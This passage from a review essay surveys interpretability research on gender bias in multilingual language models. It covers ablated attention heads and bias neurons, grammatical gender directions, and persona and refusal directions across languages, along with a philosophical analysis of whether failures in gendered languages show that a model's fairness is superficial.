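Manna and colleagues studied attention heads in models that were writing gendered languages. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier words as it writes the next one. When a model translates "the housekeeper … because she helped" into Italian, some heads give a lot of weight to *she* as the model writes the article and noun for "housekeeper". The researchers ranked all the heads by this weight, separately for sentences with *he* and with *she*, and switched off up to 20 of the highest-ranked ones at once.

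They measured the effect on the article, where gender first appears. Article and noun agreed in 97 to 100 per cent of the translations they could check, so the article is a good indicator of the noun's gender. They left out German because its articles also change with grammatical case, so *der*, for example, can be masculine or feminine depending on the sentence.

The test included only sentence pairs that the model had translated correctly for both *he* and *she*, and only cases where the right article was initially more probable. The table shows how often the wrong gender then became more probable. Each cell gives the percentage for *she* sentences, then for *he* sentences, with the number of heads switched off in brackets.

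| Model | Italian | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 74.3 / 9.5 (4) | 79.1 / 4.3 (5) | 74.7 / 6.2 (6) |
| GemmaX2 | 49.6 / 8.2 (12) | 51.9 / 8.1 (17) | 51.1 / 5.0 (17) |
| TowerPlus | 27.2 / 0.6 (7) | 27.8 / 1.4 (16) | 19.2 / 0.6 (15) |

These heads make up only 0.4 to 2.5 per cent of all heads in the models. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the probabilities almost unchanged, so general damage to the model can't explain the effect. However, the researchers set the number of heads for each cell at the point where the effect levelled off, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

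In GemmaX2's Italian translations, 70 per cent of the *she* sentences flipped from feminine to masculine if the job was stereotypically male, compared with 31 per cent if it was stereotypically female. The job's stereotype made little difference in TowerPlus.

Manna and colleagues interpret feminine forms as corrections to a masculine default, which the model overrides only when the text gives a clear signal. If the attention heads that carry this signal stop working, the model goes back to the masculine.

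The difference between *she* and *he* can arise even when the model uses both pronouns equally, so it doesn't show that the model ignores *he*. In the earlier example, the model favors the masculine by 9 to 1 without a cue. If each pronoun multiplies the odds of its own gender by 81, the feminine leads by 9 to 1 after *she*, and the masculine leads by 729 to 1 after *he*. Blocking either pronoun returns the odds to 9 to 1 for the masculine, which flips the gender in the *she* sentence but not in the *he* sentence.

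If the selected heads carried all the information about *she*, switching them off should make masculine forms about as common as they are without any cue. This is roughly what happened in TowerInstruct, where 74 to 79 per cent of the *she* sentences flipped to masculine, compared with a masculine share of 73 to 78 per cent without a cue. In TowerPlus, only 19 to 28 per cent flipped, although its masculine share without a cue is around 90 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of sentences, but it suggests that much of the information about *she* takes other routes in TowerPlus. Manna and colleagues selected heads by how directly the heads attend to the pronoun, and acknowledge that this misses indirect routes.

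The result suggests that a constraint that weakens a model's gender signals in general could make English text more neutral but turn correctly feminine translations masculine in Italian or Spanish. The study also identifies parts of a model that developers could train separately. It doesn't show that training them separately would help people of unknown gender, because every sentence in the ablation test contained *he* or *she*.

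### Whether languages share the same machinery

A correction made in English is more likely to carry over to Spanish if the model uses the same internal components in both languages. Manna and colleagues found that the attention heads that gave the most weight to the pronoun were largely the same for Italian, Spanish, French and German. But the pronoun was always in an English sentence, so the overlap may only mean that a model processes English the same way in each case.

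Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, tested the question more directly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each meant to respond to a narrow range of inputs. Some of the features they selected responded to gendered pronouns and others to family words such as "mother". They switched the features off one at a time and measured how the bias changed in English, Spanish and Dutch.

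For each feature, they calculated

language specificity = (standard deviation of the change across languages) / (average size of the change)

and called the effect independent of language if the result was below 0.5. A feature whose removal changes bias by −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 in the three languages scores about 0.16 and passes. One whose removal changes it by −0.02, −0.20 and +0.08 scores about 1.2 and fails. The average size is the same in both cases, but the second feature's removal reduces bias in two languages and increases it in the other.

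Only 6 to 18 per cent of the features passed. Taken at face value, this means that removing a feature because it caused bias in English would usually have a different effect in Spanish or Dutch. But the figure depends partly on how researchers divide up the activations. For Llama 3.1, the share was 18 per cent with features from one autoencoder and 7 per cent with features from another. Many of the effects were also close to zero, where random variation between languages can easily push the score above 0.5, so the true amount of sharing could be higher.

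The study covers six social categories, including age and disability, so it is not specifically about gender. No feature had a stable effect across all six.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also found that, in all three models they tested, associations were easiest to detect at a middle layer, where a simple classifier could best tell stereotyped answers from correct ones, but affected the output most at the last layer. The two layers were separated by 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth. Researchers therefore can't tell from a high encoded bias score in the middle of a model how much that bias will affect the text. They have to intervene to find out, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did when they removed the gender direction.

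Single neurons linked to bias, the smallest units of the network, overlap somewhat more between languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons that promote stereotyped answers in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They gave models sentences with a gap, such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". Then they raised each neuron's activation step by step from zero to its normal level and added up its effect on the difference between the two probabilities. They counted the 500 neurons with the largest effects in each language as that language's bias neurons.

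Each pair of languages shared between 6.6 and 30.6 per cent of these neurons. This is far more than chance would produce, since the models have hundreds of thousands of neurons and two random sets of 500 would have almost none in common. English and Chinese had some of the highest overlaps (30.6 per cent in Llama), although their grammar and writing systems are very different. Pairs with Filipino, which has the least training text of the four languages, had low overlaps.

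Gamboa and colleagues think the amount of training text matters more than the type of language. Their sentences don't fully isolate the effect of training text, because the Filipino ones covered only gender and sexuality, while those for the other languages also covered subjects such as religion and age. Some of the Filipino neurons may differ from those for the other languages because the stereotypes were different.

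To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers switched off a set chosen with material from all four languages. They then asked the models questions about two people without enough information to answer, where the right response is that nobody can tell. The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped choices − 1)

where the share counts only answers that pick one of the two people. The table shows this score next to the models' accuracy on general questions in the same languages.

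| Model | Bias score | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

Llama had the largest reduction in bias but also the largest loss of general ability. A model that answered at random would have a bias score of zero, so some of Llama's improvement could come from lost ability rather than greater fairness. Olmo lost much less ability, and its bias still fell by about a quarter.

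German is the only one of the four languages with masculine and feminine noun classes. In Llama and Gemma, switching off the neurons reduced bias more in German than in the other languages, but in Olmo it reduced bias less in German. As with the constraints on output, grammatical gender doesn't predict where switching off the neurons works.

### Gender that the grammar needs

In English, a debiasing method can remove a lot of information about gender before the text becomes ungrammatical. A Spanish model needs that information all the time. It has to represent *mesa* ("table") as feminine, Ana as a woman, and "lawyer" by itself as indicating neither gender. Debiasing should remove only the assumption that the lawyer is a man. If that assumption shares components with the information the model needs, removing it will damage that information too.

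Even in English, stereotypes are hard to separate from facts about gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested prompts whose answer follows from a word's meaning, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", and prompts that invite a stereotype, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". It found the smallest set of connections that Llama 3.1 needed for each task. The set for identifying gender from a stereotype was also enough for identifying gender from a pronoun.

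They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 per cent, but the average probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91.5 to 79.9 per cent. Llama had ranked the right answer first for every factual prompt. Afterwards, it ranked the wrong gender first in 5.5 per cent of them and a neutral word first in another 5 per cent. On a test made up only of stereotyped prompts, the change would have looked like an improvement. Limisiewicz and colleagues designed their edit to avoid this kind of damage, but it still removed more than half of the factual signal.

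On the stereotyped prompts, most of the lost probability went to neutral words such as *they* and *person*, whose probability rose from 3 to 29 per cent. This is easy in English, but in a Spanish sentence about one lawyer, the next word after the article has to be masculine or feminine. The ablation results from Manna and colleagues suggest that much of the probability would go to the masculine word. Veloso and Schütze worked only in English and leave open how far their findings apply to languages with grammatical gender.

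Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate the gender of nouns from the gender of people in Spanish and French. They started from about 6,000 nouns for things in each language, half masculine and half feminine, instead of from *he* and *she*. They put each noun into short, bland sentences and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages should mostly reflect grammar, because objects such as tables have no social role. It won't be entirely free of other associations, since writers have long described the moon, *la luna*, as feminine and the sun, *el sol*, as masculine.

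When the researchers removed this direction from the activations, the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things shrank by 96 to 99 per cent, while the gap between the members of job pairs such as *actor* and *actriz* shrank by only 8 to 24 per cent. Grammatical gender and the gender of people therefore seem to be largely separable in these models. Finding the direction from natural Wikipedia sentences usually worked slightly less well for the nouns for things, presumably because those sentences contain more associations unrelated to grammar.

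The exact percentages warrant some caution because the paper describes the measurement inconsistently. In one place, it describes measuring the remaining gap along the direction the researchers had just removed, which would always give zero for both jobs and things. Elsewhere it refers to a separate direction for the gender of people, and only that version fits the published scores. The models are also small and represent text without writing it, so the study doesn't test whether sentences stay grammatical.

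Removing the grammatical direction is more useful for measuring bias than for correcting a model's writing, since it would make the model's Spanish less grammatical. A researcher repeating the Bouchouchi study in Spanish could subtract this direction first, so that a feminine noun would not count as an association with women. But the same direction may not work in every gendered language. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined how much of a model's information about grammatical gender is shared between languages. According to Xiao and Li's summary of research on that subject, this information carries over better between languages with similar gender categories, and whether the languages are related matters less. A direction from Spanish might therefore suit French better than German or Polish, which also have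 a neuter.

### Neurons for neutral wording

A developer could try to strengthen whatever produces neutral text instead of removing a bias. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral English sentences. The models had to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms while the neurons for the other two were switched off.

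Most of these neurons were in the first few layers, whereas Gamboa and colleagues found most of Llama's bias neurons in the last two. Both results could be correct, because the first search was for neurons that respond to words like *she*, while Gamboa and colleagues looked for neurons that make a stereotyped answer more likely. A developer therefore can't locate "gender" in a model without first deciding which aspect of gender to look for.

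The effects on wording were small. In Qwen, on the larger of two test sets, the share of feminine words in feminine rewrites rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra word in 590. The share of neutral words in neutral rewrites rose by 0.22 points. The same intervention lowered that share by 0.31 points in Llama, and on the smaller test set it did not raise it in either model. Masculine and feminine wording responded more reliably, though not in every case.

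Human judges saw a larger benefit. They rated about 97 per cent of the rewrites as having the intended gender form, compared with 86 per cent without the intervention. One judge found that every rewrite kept its meaning, but the other thought that 14 per cent did not, about twice as many as without the intervention. These ratings combine all three gender forms, so they don't show whether neutral rewrites improved.

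Gender-neutral wording would probably be harder to locate in Spanish. You et al. could recognise it in English by a list of words such as *they*, *person* and *individual*, but few Spanish words mark a sentence as neutral. *El equipo jurídico* ("the legal team") consists of masculine words that also appear in sentences that aren't neutral, so neurons that respond to particular words might not distinguish it from *el abogado cansado* ("the tired lawyer").

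## What a failure in another language shows about a model's dispositions

Suppose a chatbot never assumes a lawyer's gender in English but makes nearly every lawyer a man in Spanish. The Spanish text seems to show that the chatbot's fairness in English was only ever a rule about English words. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A model with a disposition to be fair will write fairly in every language it knows.
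2. This model knows Spanish but does not write fairly in it.
3. Therefore, the model has no disposition to be fair.
4. Fair behaviour in English comes either from such a disposition or from a surface constraint.
5. Therefore, this model's fairness in English comes from a surface constraint.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so the argument depends on steps 1, 2 and 4.

Step 4 is the easiest to reject. Debiasing by training changes a model's weights, yet its effects often weaken in other languages, so a model could learn to write fairly only in English. That tendency would be too narrow to count as a general disposition, but unlike a filter, it would remain if someone removed every filter and instruction. A failure in Spanish can therefore show that a model's fairness is narrow without showing that it is superficial.

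### How much one failure proves

Step 1 is too strong as it stands, since a model with a real tendency to be fair could still fail sometimes. A weaker version treats each failure as evidence:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure | disposition) / P(failure | surface constraint)

Suppose that, before testing, a model is equally likely to have a fair disposition or only a surface constraint on its English output (all the numbers here are invented). In Finnish, which has one pronoun for everyone, a model with the disposition might fail a test 10 per cent of the time, and a model with only the constraint 60 per cent. One failure then makes the constraint six times as likely as the disposition. In Hebrew, where neutral wording is much harder, the two models might fail 70 and 90 per cent of the time, so one failure makes the constraint only about 1.3 times as likely.

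Failures in gendered languages may be common, but each one is weak evidence about a model's dispositions because the grammar forces a choice of gender. A failure in a language that doesn't force this choice is stronger evidence. For example, Choi and colleagues found that Claude's ratings in Korean exaggerated the gap between men's and women's personalities.

### Missing skill, missing norms and faulty measures

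In Hebrew, a lack of skill can look like a lack of fairness. "I am tired" is *ani ayef* for a man and *ani ayefa* for a woman, but the past-tense *avadti*, "I worked", is the same for both, so a skilled writer can keep a narrator's gender open by choosing tenses carefully. This doesn't help with the tired lawyer, who is described in the third person, because Hebrew past-tense verbs mark gender for "he" and "she". The writer has to restructure the sentence, and a model that can't do so will write the masculine or the feminine regardless of its tendencies.

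The models that Savoldi and colleagues tested fit this explanation, because they often recognised that a sentence needed neutral wording but failed to produce it.

Step 2 also assumes that the language has an agreed standard of fair writing. Polish has at least two conflicting standards. Microsoft's *Polish Localization Style Guide* recommends *współpracownicy*, "co-workers", and advises against the pair *koleżanki i koledzy*, "female and male colleagues". But Polish uses *współpracownicy* both for men and for mixed groups, and Wróblewska and Żuk want Polish text to mark all genders explicitly, with feminine forms beside such masculine ones. A model that wrote only *współpracownicy* would follow Microsoft's advice but not meet Wróblewska and Żuk's standard. If it failed a test, that would reflect which standard the testers had chosen and would be little evidence about the model's dispositions.

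A test can also misread the grammar. Wróblewska and Żuk point out that *osoba*, "person", is feminine but does not specify anyone's gender. A program that counted endings would record a woman where the model had avoided assigning a gender, as it would with the Italian *persona*. More sophisticated judges also make mistakes, as GPT-4o did with the meeting summaries in Sitaram and colleagues' work.

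### Masked dispositions

A glass packed in foam may survive a fall, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the foam masks the disposition: the glass still tends to break, but the foam prevents it from breaking. Such cases are a problem for the simple theory that a thing has a disposition only if it would show the behaviour in the right circumstances, and therefore for step 1, which relies on that theory.

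A filter can mask a model's bias. If a program replaces *abogado* (masculine "lawyer") with neutral wording whenever the context doesn't support the masculine, readers see fair text even though the model still favours the masculine, and the masculine forms return once the program is off. The filter also makes the model look disposed to be fair. Philosophers call this mimicking. For example, a sturdy cup wired to an explosive will shatter when it falls, even though it isn't fragile. Training can have a partly similar effect, since Bouchouchi and colleagues found that it reduced expressed bias far more than encoded bias.

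Grammar can mask a disposition to be fair. Suppose a model tends to leave unknown genders open, and does so in English by writing *they*. If it can't reword a Spanish sentence about a tired lawyer to avoid marking gender, it may produce the same output as a model that assumes all lawyers are men.

The claim that grammar is hiding a model's fair disposition can excuse any failure, so anyone who makes it should be able to say what would reveal that disposition. We can test whether a glass packed in foam is fragile by removing the foam. Similarly, we can test the model with a sentence in which neutral wording is easy, such as one where it could use the Spanish *fuerte* ("strong"), which has the same form in the masculine and feminine.

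The test by Dawkins and colleagues came close to this. The translation systems hardly changed their use of neutral adjectives when the gender of *I* or *you* was unspecified, so grammar was probably not hiding a tendency toward neutral wording in those systems.

The meeting summaries are harder to interpret. GPT-4o made far fewer gender assumptions with instructions adapted to each language, so it had much of the skill it needed, but this doesn't show that it is disposed to avoid such assumptions without those instructions. On the other hand, the basic prompt included a request for every participant's gender, which could have masked a tendency to leave gender open.

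### Whether a model has the same character in every language

Step 1 also assumes that a model has one set of dispositions across languages. It might instead behave like different writers in different languages. Notes from Poland (2025) describes a study in which Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda found that ChatGPT's responses on politically sensitive subjects were more conservative in Polish than in Swedish. The researchers think the responses reflect local attitudes, because most of the Polish text used in training comes from Poland and most of the Swedish text from Sweden. Polish opinions on abortion, for instance, are among the most conservative in Europe, while Swedish opinions are among the most liberal. If the researchers are right, a model could have different stable tendencies in Polish and Swedish, and neither would be a surface constraint.

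Researchers can look for such differences in a model's activations. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the character that a chatbot presents by default, which they call the assistant persona. They asked Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, 50 questions such as "Describe what happiness means to you" in each of 31 languages. The model answered once as itself and once in each of 30 roles, including a doctor, a prisoner and an alien. Another model picked out the answers that fully played the role. For each language, the researchers then calculated

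v = average activation as the assistant − average activation in a role

This is the same kind of calculation that gives a gender direction. They compared each language's direction with the English one using cosine similarity:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| × |v₂|)

Here |v| is the length of v. The result is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Cosine similarity to English ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, averaging 0.743. Even the Swahili figure indicates some overlap, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would nearly always have a similarity close to zero. Random variation explains little of the difference between languages. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886. The standard correction for that much noise would raise Swahili's similarity to English only to about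 0.41.

The similarity rose with the amount of text available in each language, which Yoo and colleagues estimated from the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

| Share of web pages | Examples | Average similarity to English | Role-play answers that fully played the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Spanish, German, Japanese | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 0.777 | 68% |
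| Under 0.1% | Tamil, Urdu, Swahili | 0.577 | 38% |

The correlation between web share and similarity was 0.77 in Qwen, 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. The direction was also longer in languages with more text, meaning that the model separated the assistant more clearly from the roles. In languages with less text, the model's ordinary state as an assistant lay further from the assistant end of the English direction.

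The last column of the table suggests that if a model is bad at playing roles in Swahili, the difference between the assistant and the roles will partly reflect that weakness. The researchers found the same trends when they used all the answers, including those that didn't fully play the role, but this doesn't remove the effect of weak role-playing. No human checked the translated prompts, and translation errors may be more common in languages with less text.

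Grammatical gender doesn't explain the pattern. Spanish, which has it, came closest to English, while Chinese, which doesn't, had a similarity of only 0.621, the lowest of any language with a large share of web pages. Chinese also had the longest direction of all 31 languages, so the model distinguished the assistant from the roles very clearly, but along a different direction than in English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona contains an element of following rules, which may come from training on politically sensitive topics, but they did not test this.

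The directions also shared some meaning. In 26 of the languages, the vocabulary that best matched the direction was "recommendations" or "policies". Qwen seems to have related but not identical assistants in different languages.

This makes a difference in the model's character between languages a plausible explanation for a failure in Swahili, but a weaker one for a failure in Spanish, the language most of the evidence on gender bias comes from. A Spanish persona so close to the English one is unlikely to have a very different attitude to fairness. But the measurement covers the assistant's character in general, and a small difference in direction could still include whatever affects gender. The 31 languages measured did not include Hebrew or Polish.

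### Refusal across languages

Refusing harmful requests is a more specific tendency, and models seem to represent it more uniformly across languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. For each language, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The languages' resulting directions were roughly parallel in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

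The models distinguished the two kinds of request less clearly outside English, however. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each request, a is its average distance from the other requests of its kind, and b is its average distance from the requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means the two groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

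| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

German, which has grammatical gender, scored about the same as Chinese and Thai, which don't. Wang and colleagues attribute Llama's fairly high score for Yoruba to harmful requests lying close together, not to a clear gap between harmful and harmless ones.

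Parallel directions with overlapping groups suggest how a model can have a disposition that still fails. A disposition has a trigger and a response. A model may have the same tendency to refuse in German as in English but detect harmful requests less reliably in German, so the trigger sometimes fails. Fairness can also fail at either point. In the tests by Savoldi and colleagues, the trigger mostly worked and the response often failed. The problem in translations from English therefore seems to differ from the problem with refusals, though a model that writes directly in Spanish could have both.

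Refusal directions are less uniform in languages with little text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis in one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions differed substantially from it. Silhouette scores fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Belarusian is the only one of these four non-English languages with masculine and feminine nouns, so grammatical gender again does not predict which languages differ. Belarusian is also closely related to Russian, which may help the model.

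Comparing languages at a single layer of the model could also miss a tendency they share. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a similarity of −0.01. It came closest to the English direction several layers later, while the Tajik direction came closest several layers earlier. Ivanova concludes that these languages have some signal related to refusal, but at a different depth.

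The persona and refusal results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of the languages in the 2025 refusal study have plenty of text, and in such languages the persona directions are also mostly close to the English ones. Chinese is the clearest exception, with a distinctive persona direction but a refusal direction roughly parallel to the English one. The comparison is only suggestive because the two results come from different models, but it is a reason to assess dispositions one at a time. A model could refuse the same requests in Chinese as in English while the rest of its character differs. Neither kind of direction measures whether a model tends to leave a person's gender unspecified.

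### How a Polish assistant refers to itself

An assistant writing in English can say "I did it" without giving itself a gender. In Polish, it has to choose between the masculine *zrobiłem* and the feminine *zrobiłam*. That choice could be evidence about the model's character or only about how it handles grammar.

*The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (Dawidek, 2026) examines how programs split Polish words into tokens. Dawidek also argues that a language model has no stable grammatical "I", and that it picks its gender from the context, often copying the forms of the person it is talking to. Dawidek presents this as an interpretation that would need a separate study of conversations.

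One conversation suggests that the topic matters too. In Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?*, Karolina Drożdż describes asking ChatGPT for help choosing a cosmetic. It offered to select some creams, using a feminine form for itself. When Drożdż asked why, it replied that Polish often associates feminine forms with helping and advising, and that it would use the masculine for neutral or technical subjects. This is a single anecdote, and ChatGPT could have given that explanation whether or not the association had influenced the verb form it had used.

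No one appears to have published a measurement of how often current models use masculine or feminine forms for themselves in Polish. A simple test would be to hold conversations about cosmetics and about programming, with users who write the feminine *zrobiłam* and users who write the masculine *zrobiłem*, and count the model's own forms. The model's gender will change with the user's if it copies the user, and with the topic if it follows stereotypes. If it defaults to the masculine, it will use *zrobiłem* in all four combinations. A model whose gender always changed with the topic would have a stable disposition to follow stereotypes, even though it lacked a stable grammatical gender.

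The available experiments measure how people perceive chatbots. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), people saw ChatGPT as gendered based on the Japanese word it used for "I". Japanese has no grammatical gender, but several of its words for "I" suggest a man or a woman. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 Americans chat in English with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Participants rated the chatbot from 0, very masculine, to 6, very feminine. When the prompt told the model to be neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint, and women gave lower ratings than men. People can therefore perceive a chatbot as gendered even when it writes in a language without grammatical gender.

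An assistant writing in Polish could often avoid choosing a gender for itself. Microsoft's guide advises translators to hide the reader's gender by using the present tense or rephrasing. *Zapomniałeś hasła?*, "Have you forgotten your password?", addresses a man, while *Nie pamiętasz hasła?*, "Don't you remember your password?", can address anyone. An assistant could replace the masculine *Sprawdziłem plik*, "I have checked the file", with *Plik jest sprawdzony*, "The file is checked". The guide doesn't discuss the speaker's gender, and one of its examples translates "I'd told Stella about that old bridesmaid's dress" with the feminine *powiedziałam*, "I told", although the English doesn't reveal the speaker's gender.

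### Testing the explanations by asking the model

A single biased sentence is consistent with all of these explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what the model will do next. A tester could ask the model to explain the gender it chose, correct the sentence, and rephrase it so that no gender shows. The model's explanation is the weakest evidence, as the Polish conversation illustrates. Corrections and rephrasings show what the model can write, but the next few sentences it writes without a reminder are better evidence of what it tends to write. The predictions below follow from the reasoning above, not from an experiment.

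| Why the sentence was gendered | Asked to explain | Asked to correct | Asked to rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The English fairness was only a surface constraint | Repeats a general rule without linking it to the gendered words | Fixes the sentence, then returns to the masculine in the next one | Succeeds on request but not unprompted, even where neutral wording is easy |
| The model tends to be fair but lacks the skill, or grammar masks the tendency | Recognises that the text gave no gender | Tries, but leaves mismatched or gendered words | Fails on hard sentences but uses easy neutral wording unprompted |
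| The language has no agreed fair form | Describes several competing forms | Chooses different forms on different attempts | Succeeds consistently once the user specifies a form |
| The test misread the grammar | Points out that the gender belongs to a noun such as *osoba* | Has nothing to correct, and any change of gender adds an error | Produces another neutral sentence, which the test may also misread |
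| The model has different dispositions in different languages | Defends the choice in one language and criticises its equivalent in another | Makes the change, then returns to that language's usual pattern | Succeeds in both languages but does so unprompted in only one |
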